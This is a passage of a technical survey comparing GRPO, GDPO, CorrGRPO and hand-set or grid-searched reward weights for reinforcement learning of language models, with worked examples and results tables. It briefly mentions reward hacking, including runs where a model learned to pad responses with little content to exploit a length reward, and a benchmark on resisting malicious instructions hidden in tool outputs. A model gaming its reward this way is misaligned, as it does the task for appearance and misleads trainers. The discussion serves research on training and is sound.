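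GDPO's largest gain over GRPO is 6.3 points on AIME, or about two problems in a competition that has 30 a year. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8 per cent before training and 29.4 per cent after training with GDPO, so the gain exists because GRPO lowered the model's accuracy, not because GDPO raised it. GDPO also cut the share of the model's responses that exceeded the length limit from 91.5 per cent to 6.5 per cent. Both methods lowered the AIME scores of the two larger models.

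In the training curves, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a near-perfect length reward within about 100 steps with both methods, while its correctness reward fell. The correctness reward then recovered and kept improving with GDPO, but with GRPO it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps. Normalising the rewards separately therefore did not stop the model from improving the easier reward first. The section on searching for weights covers the results Liu and colleagues got when they varied the weight of the length reward.

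For programming, they used a 7-billion-parameter model and two or three rewards. The first was the share of tests passed. The second was a length reward given only to programs that pass every test, a design covered in its own section below. The optional third rewarded code that runs without errors.

With two rewards, GDPO had a higher pass rate than GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. With three, the pass rates were nearly the same. GRPO was ahead by 0.3 and 0.1 points on two benchmarks, GDPO was ahead by 0.7 on one, and they tied on the fourth. GDPO still did better on the secondary goals, as its share of overlong responses was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower than GRPO's and its share of programs with errors was 0.7 to 2 points lower.

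### Comparisons by other teams

Other teams have had more mixed results. Olaleye and colleagues ran GRPO and GDPO in the same code on a tool-calling task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They set the secondary rewards for format, length and structure to zero unless the response had a positive accuracy score.

| Number of rewards | Training reward, GRPO / GDPO | Held-out accuracy, GRPO / GDPO |
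|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 / 0.985 | 0.479 / 0.474 |
| 3 | 1.013 / 1.089 | 0.397 / 0.446 |
| 4 | 1.116 / 1.257 | 0.519 / 0.516 |

The first two rows average seven runs. The last row averages three runs for the training reward and two for held-out accuracy. With three rewards, GDPO did better on both measures, and its held-out accuracy varied much less across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.012 against 0.076 for GRPO. With four rewards, GDPO had a clearly higher training reward but no higher held-out accuracy.

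*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared GDPO and GRPO on a small internal model at the Chinese company Meituan, trained on a mix of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. Each method did better on three of the seven benchmarks, and they tied on the other. GDPO's clearest gain was in following explicit instructions (78.6 against 76.5 per cent), while GRPO was ahead in competition mathematics (60.2 against 58.5) and creative writing (26.1 against 24.0).

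*Two is better than one* (2026) reports that GDPO worked better than the plain combination when training Qwen2.5-1.5B with two rewards, one a combined score for answer clusters and format and the other for the model's own certainty. With separate normalisation, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems held its peak of 73.0 per cent through training, whereas with the plain combination it peaked early and then gradually fell.

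In contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, lists four attempts with variants of GDPO, none of which beat a baseline that gave secondary rewards only for correct responses. It attributes the first failure, a plain GDPO run with five rewards, to a diluted correctness signal. This explanation is consistent with Ichihara and colleagues' formula, which gives correctness a correlation of only 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with the advantage when five rewards are uncorrelated and equally weighted. However, these results are weak evidence against GDPO in general, because one of the four runs was unstable or crashed and another ran out of memory.

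### Rare successes and noisy scores

Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation gives rare successes a large advantage. If one response in a group of 16 earns a 0-or-1 reward, its standardised score is √15 = 3.87, and each of the other 15 gets −0.26. Standard GRPO, which normalises the sum of the rewards, would give the same scores if this were the only reward. When a second reward also varies, normalising the sum usually reduces the effect, but normalising each reward separately does not.

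Suppose the question-answering team gives correctness a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.5. Of 16 responses, eight are correct and long, seven are wrong and long, and one is wrong and brief.

| Response | Number | Weighted sum | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, long | 8 | 1 | +0.97 | +0.87 |
| Wrong, brief | 1 | 0.5 | −0.06 | +0.94 |
| Wrong, long | 7 | 0 | −1.10 | −1.13 |

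GRPO slightly discourages the brief wrong answer, but normalising each reward separately reinforces it more than any right answer, even though correctness has twice the weight. When a trainer adds the raw scores, any brevity weight below 1 keeps a right answer ahead of a wrong one. With separate normalisation, the weight would have to be below 0.48 for this group, and that limit changes with the group's make-up.

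Bai and colleagues measured how unevenly GDPO distributes its updates. For each prompt, they calculated the largest absolute advantage as a share of the sum of all absolute advantages. When one response in 16 succeeds, that share is half. They report that such concentration was common under GDPO for all four of their task types, so a few responses could drive the whole update.

Their method replaces the ordinary standardisation. For each reward, it sorts the scores, measures the gaps between neighbouring scores and shrinks the large gaps with a logarithm. It then uses these gaps to space the responses between 0 and 1, and converts the positions into values on a normal curve. A response with an unusually high score still ranks first, but it can no longer be far ahead of the rest. On the small model, this step alone raised instruction following from 78.6 to 81.7 per cent and creative writing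 from 24.0 to 27.5, but lowered the score on a benchmark of hard prompts from 14.0 to 12.3.

Noise is a separate problem. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, proves that dividing by the standard deviation sets a minimum error for the estimated update, and that this minimum is proportional to 1/variance. A reward that one response in 16 earns has a variance of 0.059, compared with 0.25 for one that half the responses earn, so its minimum error is 4.3 times as high for the same amount of noise. The minimum is zero when there is no noise, so the result matters more for learned scores than for exact checkers.

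The proof concerns GRPO's division of the total reward by its standard deviation, but separate normalisation divides each reward in the same way. Suppose a group's responses are equally readable, and the readability model's scores differ only by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. If half the answers are right and both weights are 1, the correlation between GRPO's advantage and these errors is 0.02. Separate normalisation raises it to 0.71. The constant that trainers add to the standard deviation is too small to prevent this.

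### Rewards that overlap

Normalising each reward separately gives them all the same spread but does not change the correlations between them. If two rewards measure nearly the same thing, the sum counts their common part twice.

In Hu and colleagues' earlier example, a third reward with a much larger scale dominated two near-duplicate rewards under GRPO. When the rewards are normalised separately and weighted equally, the near-duplicates dominate instead. Their correlation with the advantage is 0.90, compared with 0.53 for the third reward.

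Hu and colleagues designed CorrGRPO to take these correlations into account. It keeps GRPO's numerator, the weighted sum minus its group mean, and changes only the divisor:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / √(sum of all pairwise correlations between the rewards).

The sum includes each reward's correlation of 1 with itself, so two uncorrelated rewards give a divisor of √2 ≈ 1.41 and two identical ones give √4 = 2. A reward that is constant in the group adds nothing to the sum. In the example with near-duplicates, GRPO divides by 3.94 and CorrGRPO by 2.32, so CorrGRPO's advantages are 1.7 times as large.

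This gives the whole group less weight when its rewards overlap. Duplicate rewards can still outweigh a third, because every response in the group has the same divisor. CorrGRPO therefore favours the same responses as GRPO in every group and changes only how much weight each prompt gets. The correlations do not depend on the rewards' scale, so the advantages still scale with the raw rewards, as in Dr.GRPO.

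The reported results are good. Hu and colleagues used seven rewards for programming, covering qualities such as valid syntax, passing all tests and speed. The table gives the average share of problems solved at the first attempt across four benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3B | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
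| 7B | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GRPO and GDPO perform about equally here except at the largest size. On tool calling, CorrGRPO raised the share of completely correct calls by 1.4 to 4.2 points over GRPO for three models, but the test set had only 80 examples. In a third task, agents had to complete a user's request while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. A combined score for usefulness and security rose from 60.1 to 89.6 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 84.5 to 86.0 per cent for a 7-billion one, but fell from 80.3 to 79.6 per cent for an 8-billion one.

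It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the correlations. CorrGRPO's advantage is Dr.GRPO's divided by a factor that depends on the correlations, but the main comparisons are with GRPO and, for programming only, GDPO. A run with Dr.GRPO would show how much of the gain comes from no longer dividing by the spread of the total reward. When Hu and colleagues used their divisor for GDPO's batch step, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell slightly, from 48.88 to 48.21 per cent.

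Whitening is a more thorough correction that transforms the standardised rewards into uncorrelated components before adding them, so that variation the rewards share counts only once. Bai and colleagues combine it with their gap-based standardisation. For the small model, the combination beat GDPO on six of the seven benchmarks, but its creative writing result fell from 24.0 to 21.5 per cent.

Olaleye and colleagues found that whitening can give the lighter of two rewards a negative weight, so that training pushes that reward down. This happens when the correlation between the rewards exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), where a and b are their original weights. For weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is 0.55. In a mathematics run with those weights, the correlation between correctness and format began at about 0.98, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. In tool calling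 with three or four rewards, their whitening method raised the training reward by almost 4 per cent over GDPO but did not improve held-out accuracy. They advise merging near-duplicate rewards or leaving them unwhitened.

### Support in training libraries

Liu and colleagues provide GDPO implementations for the training libraries verl, Hugging Face's TRL, and NVIDIA's NeMo-RL, and used verl for their own experiments. Olaleye and colleagues used the GDPO team's patched copy of TRL 0.18, so anyone following either paper should check that their installation includes the GDPO change.

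The trainer must receive the rewards as separate scores. If a team adds them inside a single reward function, the trainer receives only their sum, and normalising each reward separately becomes the same as GRPO's usual calculation, apart from the batch step. Olaleye and colleagues warn of a related wiring error that reduces training to a single reward.

Filters need the same check. The published verl settings for the mathematics runs turn on a group filter that uses the sequence reward. If that reward is the total, the filter can discard a group whose totals are equal before the trainer standardises the individual rewards. With three or more rewards, the discarded groups can include some in which separate normalisation would have produced a difference between responses.

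The two-response example is a quick test of an installation. With equal weights and the batch step switched off, a response that beats the other on both rewards should get twice the advantage of one that beats the other on only one. If the two advantages are equal, the trainer is still adding the scores before normalising them.

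## How practitioners set weights by hand

Someone has to choose the weights whether a trainer normalises the total reward or each reward separately. The teams in this section chose them by hand, using judgement, a rule of thumb or a few trial runs. One reason is that each training run can take a lot of compute. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, but a run on their larger dataset still took about 48 hours on eight GPUs. They considered extensive tuning impractical and relied on small pilot tests.

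### What published recipes report

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that collects several facts from a website and returns them as one structured answer. Its reward is

correctness + 0.3 × format + 0.5 × process.

The correctness reward gives partial credit for each part of the answer, the format reward checks the tags, and the process reward uses a rule to score productive use of the search and browsing tools. The paper lists the weights among its training settings without explaining the choice. All three of its training runs use the same weights, so the results don't show how other values would perform.

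An audit of individual responses found that this reward gave too much credit to poor answers. In one case the agent stopped after six rounds with an answer that scored 0 for correctness but still received 0.8 of a possible 1.8. In another it found two of seven items and received 1.58, partly because its correctness score of 0.78 was too high. The paper suggests cutting both secondary weights to 0.1 or less and giving the process reward only when correctness is above zero, but reports no training run with these changes.

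Smaller weights would help only in groups where correctness varies. If every answer scores 0 for correctness, GRPO's normalisation cancels the reduction in weight, as it did for brevity in the earlier example. Giving the process reward only to answers that are at least partly correct would not fix this, because the format reward alone could produce advantages just as large.

Partial credit reduces the number of groups in which every answer scores zero. In the paper's logged training samples, 6.5 per cent of answers scored above zero under exact matching, compared with 35 per cent under a judge model that allowed partial credit. If all prompts were equally hard, 67 per cent of groups of six, the size the paper used, would contain only zeros under exact matching, compared with 8 per cent under the judge model. These figures are only a rough guide, because the partial-credit sample had just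 80 answers and the main runs used a different partial-credit rule.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, states that the accuracy and format rewards had the same weight for DeepSeek-R1-Zero but doesn't explain why. For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a language consistency reward, the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language, because the earlier model mixed English and Chinese. They added this score directly to the rest of the reward, which amounts to a weight of 1. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency declined without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics results were about the same and coding results were slightly worse, which the researchers accepted in exchange for more readable output.

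A length weight can also reflect what a developer wants a product to do. DeepSeek-V3.2 combined a rule-based outcome reward with a length penalty and a language reward for reasoning and agent tasks. Willison's blog post *DeepSeek-V3.2* quotes the developer's explanation that a second version, Speciale, was trained only on reasoning data and with a reduced length penalty, but the quote does not include the size of the reduction. DeepSeek (2025) describes the standard version as balancing reasoning and length, and Speciale as stronger on complex tasks but needing more tokens. Because the training data also differed, comparing the two models does not isolate the penalty's effect. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) still lists token efficiency as a weakness, since the model typically needs longer outputs than Google's Gemini-3.0-Pro to match its quality.

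Other teams give a small bonus for good format, or score the answer only if the format is correct. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), on efficient reasoning, gives 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for good format. *FEVO* (2025), on financial reasoning, and *DeepResearcher* (2025), on web research, give badly formatted responses a fixed penalty without scoring the answer. *MMSearch-R1* (2025), on models that search the web with text and images, gives accuracy and format weights that add up to 1, and multiplies the accuracy score by a penalty factor if the response relied on a search.

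*HUOZIIME* (2026) describes a text-input system that runs on the user's device, and sums a format score and a task score without weights. *ConRub-Med* (2026) covers medical question answering and subtracts a penalty for very long responses. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) trains models that answer questions about images. It combines three measures of agreement with the reference answer, then uses a threshold to convert the result to +1 or −1.

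The last column of the table gives any reason or method that accompanies the definition of the weights.

| Recipe | Rewards and ranges | Weights | Reason or method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Accuracy; format; share of words in the target language, 0 to 1 | Accuracy and format equal; language added directly | None for the values |
| *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* | Correctness, format and process, each up to 1 | 1, 0.3, 0.5 | None |
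| Li, Xu and colleagues | Topic match and closeness to a target length, each up to 1 | 2/spread for topic, 1/spread for length, rescaled to add up to 1 | Measured spreads; factor of 2 chosen on development data |
| *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* | Correctness and format, 0 or 1 | 1, 0.1 | Similar to DeepSeek-R1's general approach |
| *FEVO* | −2 for bad format, −1.5 for a wrong answer, 2 for a right one; −0.5 for mixed language | Built into the scores | None for the values |
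| *DeepResearcher* | −1 for bad format, otherwise word overlap with the reference answer, 0 to 1 | Built into the scores | None for the value of −1 |
| *MMSearch-R1* | Accuracy and format, 0 or 1 | 1 − α, α | Described as a weighting coefficient |
| *HUOZIIME* | Format score; task score that depends on the type of prompt | Plain sum | None |
| *ConRub-Med* | Average over medical criteria, −1 to 1; length penalty, −1 to 0 | 1, 1 | None for the values |
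| *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* | Similar meaning, factual consistency and matching entities | Set by α and β, each from 0 to 1 | Described as tunable |

The length penalty in *ConRub-Med* starts after 6,144 tokens and reaches its full size at 8,192, so its weight of 1 has no effect in groups where no response exceeds 6,144 tokens.

In *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, the weights affect which answers pass the threshold. All failing answers get the same score, so GRPO cannot magnify small differences between them. The drawback is that an answer just below the threshold scores no better than a completely wrong one.

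### Putting the recipes on one scale

Shifting or rescaling all the totals doesn't change GRPO's advantages, so recipes that look different can be compared by setting each one's worst possible total to 0 and its best to 1. Without the language penalty, *FEVO*'s scores of −2, −1.5 and 2 become 0, 0.125 and 1, with 0.125 going to a well-formatted wrong answer.

The next table gives this figure for five recipes, assuming that DeepSeek's accuracy and format rewards are each 0 or 1. The last column applies each recipe to the same group of eight answers: two right with full secondary credit, three wrong with full secondary credit, and three wrong with none.

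| Recipe | Rescaled total of a wrong answer with full secondary credit | Its advantage in the example group |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* | 0.09 | −0.47 |
| *FEVO* | 0.125 | −0.42 |
| *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* | 0.44 | +0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.5 | +0.16 |
| *DeepResearcher* | 0.5 | +0.16 |

The first two recipes discourage the well-presented wrong answers, while the other three slightly reinforce them. In this group, the switch from discouraging to reinforcing happens at a rescaled total of 0.4. If the two right answers were also wrong, the recipes would all have the same effect.

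### Common scales, large main weights and defaults

One rule of thumb is to put every reward on a scale from 0 to 1, which prevents accidental differences in range. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, accuracy and format rewards typically give 1 for success and either 0 or −1 for failure. Suppose a team pairs an accuracy reward of 1 or 0 with a format reward of 1 or −1 and gives both a weight of 1. Bad format then lowers the total reward twice as much as a wrong answer does. If responses earn each reward half the time and the two are uncorrelated, the advantage has a correlation of 0.89 with the format reward and 0.45 with the accuracy reward. If both rewards ran from 0 to 1, each correlation would be 0.71.

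Rewards with the same range can still have different spreads. DeepSeek's language score can run from 0 to 1, but if nearly all responses in a group score between 0.9 and 1, its spread might be 0.03. If the accuracy reward's spread were 0.5, the language score's correlation with the advantage would be about 0.06. The language score would then matter mainly in groups where the responses tie on accuracy and format. That could be enough to keep the language consistent, but the paper does not report the spreads needed to check this.

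Another rule is to give the main reward the largest weight. When every reward is 0 or 1, a right answer is certain to outscore a wrong one only if the main weight exceeds the sum of the secondary weights. The web-agent recipe meets this condition, since 1 is more than 0.3 + 0.5, but its main reward gives partial credit. An answer that is 70 per cent correct and earns no secondary credit therefore scores 0.7, less than the 0.8 that a completely wrong answer can earn.

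The reward with the largest weight also doesn't always have the most influence. Suppose correctness has a spread of 0.2 in a group, and half the responses earn each secondary reward. After weighting, the spreads are 0.2 for correctness, 0.15 for format and 0.25 for process. If the rewards are uncorrelated, their correlations with the advantage are 0.57, 0.42 and 0.71. The process reward has half the weight of correctness but more effect on which responses training reinforces.

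Many teams will start with their library's default weights. Hugging Face's trainer gives every reward a weight of 1 unless the user sets other values, so each reward's influence depends on its scale and spread. This can work well for format, which models often learn quickly, so the format reward soon varies little. If 99 per cent of responses have the right format and half are correct, the format reward has a correlation of 0.20 with the advantage, while the accuracy reward has a correlation of 0.98. The default is riskier for a secondary reward that keeps varying, such as readability scored out of 100.

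Under separate normalisation, the same default gives uncorrelated rewards equal influence, so a team that switches methods should choose its weights again.

### Matching measured spreads

Li, Xu and colleagues measured the standard deviation of each reward on about 5 per cent of the training data and set each weight to 1 divided by that number. They then doubled the topic weight, choosing the factor of two by performance on development data. If the measured standard deviations also hold within groups and the rewards are uncorrelated, the topic reward has a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage and the length reward 0.45, whatever their original scales.

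This rule comes closest to setting effective weights on purpose, but it uses the standard deviation across prompts, which can differ from the standard deviation within a group. Some news stories may be easier to match on topic than others, which widens the spread across prompts without making the summaries of any one story differ more. Suppose the topic score has a standard deviation of 0.05 across the sample but 0.03 within groups, while the length score has 0.20 and 0.19. An intended 2 to 1 ratio of topic influence to length influence then becomes about 1.3 to 1. Generating several responses per prompt and averaging the within-group variances would give a better estimate.

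The spreads also change during training. In pilot tests without effective length control, summaries were up to five times the target length. Suppose the length score has a spread of 0.3 when the team sets the weights and 0.05 once the model has learned the target. If the topic spread stays the same, topic's influence rises from twice that of length to 12 times. This may be acceptable for a length limit, because the length reward regains influence if lengths start to vary. It would be a problem if the team wanted to keep two goals balanced throughout training, in which case the team could adjust the weights as training proceeds.

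The resulting models did well. On news summaries, the small model's score on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, rose from 27.2 to 39.6. An ablation, a test that changes one part of a method, compared versions of the topic score but did not compare the weights with equal weights. The improvement is therefore evidence for the rewards as a whole rather than for the weighting rule.

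### Adding one reward at a time

A team can also start with the main reward and add the others separately. One benefit is that some of them may turn out to be unnecessary. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* cites experiments in which models quickly learned the desired format from a good prompt and an accuracy reward alone. It concludes that format rewards are sometimes unnecessary and warns that they can encourage reward hacking.

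DeepSeek added some of its rewards incrementally. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had accuracy and format rewards, and the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 added the language reward. The second stage used learned preference rewards for general prompts, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

Each new reward also changes the influence of the existing ones. If accuracy has a weighted spread of 0.5 and format has one of 0.1, accuracy has a correlation of 0.98 with the advantage. Adding an uncorrelated third reward with a weighted spread of 0.5 lowers the correlation to 0.70, even though accuracy's weight is unchanged. If accuracy then falls, the new reward may conflict with correctness or may just be too strong. A second run with a smaller weight on the new reward would help distinguish the two.

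### A student comparison of simple and complex rewards

*Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta's bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, compares three hand-set reward designs on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 questions with six sampled responses per question, ran each design with five random seeds, and tested the models on about 1,300 questions. In every design, a response with the wrong format received a total reward of zero.

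| | Two rewards | Four rewards | Five rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy weight | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Format weight | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Length weight | none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Non-repetition weight | none | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight for step markers such as "First" | none | none | 0.1 |
| Average test accuracy | 48.4% | 22.8% | 29.9% |
| Average response length in tokens | 287 | 412 | 385 |

Training with four rewards collapsed in three of the five runs. With two rewards, all five runs improved steadily, and 64.9 per cent of responses contained step-by-step markers although the model was not rewarded for them. Pradipta concludes that using fewer rewards works better.

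The four-reward design followed the rule about the main weight. Among well-formatted responses, a right answer always scored at least 0.84 more than a wrong one. However, the length reward ranged from −0.9 to 1.8 instead of 0 to 1, and it rose with length up to a cap for both right and wrong answers. After weighting, lengthening a very short response to the cap added 0.1 to the score of a right answer and 0.08 to the score of a wrong one.

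Pradipta included the non-repetition reward to stop the model from exploiting this, but it could lower the total reward by at most 0.05. The model could therefore still gain by repeating text up to the cap if a right answer was shorter than half the cap, or a wrong one shorter than about 42 per cent of it. His analysis of the collapsed runs is consistent with this, as the models learned to write long responses with little content. Normalisation would have made the problem worse in groups without a right answer. At a success rate of 20 per cent, about 26 per cent of groups of six contain no right answer.

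A project of this size can show that a plausible set of weights fails in a particular setting. With 1,300 test questions, the sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points per model, far less than the gaps between the designs. The evidence that the four-reward design is less stable is weaker, because if both designs were equally likely to collapse, all three failures would still fall in the four-reward group about one time in 12. That design's average of 22.8 per cent also combines collapsed and successful runs, so it may not describe how the design performs when training stays stable.

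The comparison cannot show which reward lowered accuracy, because moving from two rewards to four added length and non-repetition together and cut the format weight from 0.2 to 0.05. The five-reward design was more accurate than the four-reward one, so accuracy did not simply fall as rewards were added. Adding one reward at a time, or keeping all four and changing only their weights, would have separated these effects.

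The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may have contributed to the instability. Pradipta used 5 × 10⁻⁵, whereas DeepSeek used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for DeepSeek-R1. Li, Xu and colleagues found that values of 10⁻⁵ or higher made their GRPO training unstable, so they used 10⁻⁶ instead. The two-reward runs were stable at 5 × 10⁻⁵, but the more complex designs might have needed a lower rate.

The thesis lists as limitations that it tested only one small model, one dataset and fixed weights. It still suggests that its principle holds at any scale, because DeepSeek succeeded with simple rewards on a much larger model. But *DeepSeek-R1* does not compare simple and complex reward designs at that size. Its one test of an extra reward, the language score, found only a slight loss in coding.

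## Searching for weights, and how search compares with hand-tuning

Hand-set weights can work well without being the best available, because the team never sees how other weights would have performed. To test other weights, the team can run a grid search. It lists a few values for each weight, trains one model for every combination, and keeps the model that scores best on a held-out measure, meaning one not used as a training reward.

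### Designing the grid

Only the ratios between weights affect GRPO's advantages, so a team can fix the main reward's weight at 1 and search over the rest. With four rewards and five levels for each weight, a full grid has 5⁴ = 625 combinations. If each level is a constant multiple of the one below, 256 of them repeat ratios from elsewhere in the grid. Fixing the main reward's weight leaves 5³ = 125 combinations to search.

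The same shortcut works for GDPO, whose batch-level normalization cancels any factor common to all weights. It works less well for Dr.GRPO, where larger secondary weights also make the updates larger. Rescaling each combination of weights to sum to 1 reduces this side effect.

The weight levels should rise by a constant factor, not a constant amount. In the readability example, a weight of 10 gave readability the same influence as correctness. The table shows readability's correlation with the advantage for two ways of spacing five levels up to 10.

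| Constant factor: weight | Correlation | Constant step: weight | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 4 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 8 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 10 | 0.71 |

None of the constant steps gives readability a minor influence, though that is probably what a team wants from a secondary reward. The table also shows why it helps to measure the spreads first. A team that hasn't measured them might search between 0.01 and 1 and conclude that the readability weight makes no difference.

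Each combination also needs more than one random seed, because two runs with identical settings can produce different results. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times with the same rewards. Its accuracy on school mathematics averaged 64.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

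That is a rough estimate from three runs, but it shows how easily chance can produce a high score in a large grid. If all 125 combinations were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the best would still be expected to score about 4.4 points above the average. One way to guard against this is to run the whole grid once, retrain the top five combinations with three new seeds each, and choose between them using only the new runs. This adds 15 runs, whereas giving every combination three seeds adds 250.

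### Choosing the winner

Choosing the model with the highest weighted sum is circular, because each model is trained to maximise a sum defined by its own combination of weights.

Suppose the question-answering team trains two models on correctness and brevity. Model A, trained with a brevity weight of 0.25, gives answers that are correct 80 per cent of the time and brief 50 per cent. Model B, trained with a brevity weight of 1, gives answers that are correct 60 per cent of the time and always brief.

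| Weights used for scoring | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness 1, brevity 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.85 |
| Correctness 1, brevity 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Each model scores higher than the other under the weights it was trained with. The totals in the training logs are 0.925 for A and 1.6 for B, so a team that compares them picks B, partly because B's maximum is 2 and A's is only 1.25. Dividing each total by its maximum doesn't solve the problem, since B still scores higher, at 0.80 to A's 0.74. By the same measure, a third model that behaved like B but was trained with a brevity weight of 9 would score 0.96. Selecting by the weighted sum therefore favours whatever weights make a high score easiest to reach.

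To choose a model, the team needs a fixed rule that does not involve the weights. For example, it could choose the model with the highest accuracy on new questions among those whose responses exceed 200 tokens at most 10 per cent of the time. To write the rule, the team also has to state its priorities as outcomes, which are easier to judge than weights.

A weight search requires two separate sets of new questions, one for choosing the weights and one for reporting the final result. If the same questions are used for both, the reported score partly reflects the luck that helped the chosen weights score highest.

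### What a grid costs

Suppose one run takes 14 hours on eight GPUs, or 112 GPU-hours. A grid of 125 runs would then take 14,000 GPU-hours, or 73 days on a single eight-GPU machine. Running every combination with three seeds would take 42,000 GPU-hours, while running the grid once and retraining only the top five combinations with three new seeds each would take 15,680. Adding a fifth reward and trying five values for its weight would multiply the number of runs in the basic grid by five.

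A full grid search is realistic for small models and short runs, but rarely for anything larger. The summarisation runs in the previous section took about 48 hours on eight GPUs, so a grid of 125 runs would need about 48,000 GPU-hours. Ahmadi and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices instead of the whole model and stopped after 500 steps. Each of their runs took about 48 minutes on one consumer GPU, so 125 runs would take about 100 GPU-hours.

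### A coarse grid for emotion recognition

*Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a grid search to weight six rewards for training a 0.5-billion-parameter model to name the emotions in short video clips. The model proposes two explanations of the scene, compares them against the evidence and then decides. Each reward ranges from 0 to 1 before weighting.

| Reward | What it measures | Weight |
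|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Match with the annotated emotions, reduced for listing too many | 4.0 |
| Evidence | Cited cues appear in the model's own list of evidence | 2.0 |
| Grounding | Described cues resemble those that human annotators verified | 2.0 |
| Citation | Reasoning refers to the competing explanations | 1.0 |
| Format | Valid structure and order of sections | 0.5 |
| Reasoning | Sections for common points, differences and a decision are all present | 0.5 |

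The paper describes the method as a coarse grid search on a validation subset, but does not list the values tested, the number of runs or the result with equal weights. Each of the six weights is 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. Testing every combination of those four values with one weight fixed would take 4⁵ = 1,024 runs, so the search probably covered only a small fraction of the combinations.

Accuracy has the largest weight but makes up less than half of the total. A completely wrong answer that earns full credit on the secondary rewards can therefore score 6 out of 10, a higher share than in any of the five hand-set recipes compared earlier. These weights break the rule of thumb about the main reward, but a search on a validation set can justify them if the validation measure reflects what the team wants.

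Liu, Zhang and colleagues also switched rewards off, which is the same as setting their weights to zero. With all rewards on, the average of a coarse and a fine accuracy score was 43.0. It fell to 38.4 without the accuracy reward, 39.3 without grounding and 40.3 without citation. With the accuracy reward alone it was 37.5. The secondary rewards evidently helped, but comparing zero with the chosen weight doesn't show whether 4.0 works better than 2.0 or 1.0.

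### GDPO's sweep of the length weight

A sweep is a grid search over a single weight. In the GDPO experiments, Liu and colleagues fixed the correctness weight at 1 and trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on the reward for staying within the 4,000-token limit. The table shows the results for AIME, the hardest of the five mathematics benchmarks, and the averages over all five. "Overlong" is the share of responses that exceed the limit.

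| Method | Length weight | AIME accuracy | AIME overlong | Average accuracy | Average overlong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO | 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO | 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 67.8% | 1.0% |
| GRPO | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 68.7% | 0.9% |
| GRPO | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 68.8% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 1.0 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
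| GDPO | 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| GDPO | 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 68.6% | 0.5% |
| GDPO | 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 69.3% | 1.6% |

Halving the length weight barely changed the share of overlong responses, and the small changes were not in a consistent direction. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised that share on AIME, to a level still below 5 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent before training. Liu and colleagues conclude that when one reward is much easier than another, moderate changes in weight do not reliably make the policy prioritise the harder one.

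Their figures suggest a further reason. Under the weighted sum, a response gains the length weight, w, by staying within the limit. Exceeding the limit therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than w. With equal weights, GRPO eliminated nearly all the long responses on AIME and lost 5.2 points of accuracy. If staying within the limit lowers the chance of a right answer by roughly that much on a typical AIME question, even a weight of 0.25 is about five times too large for longer reasoning to increase the reward. The four weights would then lead to different behavior only on the few questions where longer reasoning helps a great deal. A grid spaced by a roughly constant factor, such as 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, would have covered the range where the accuracy gain and the length reward are close.

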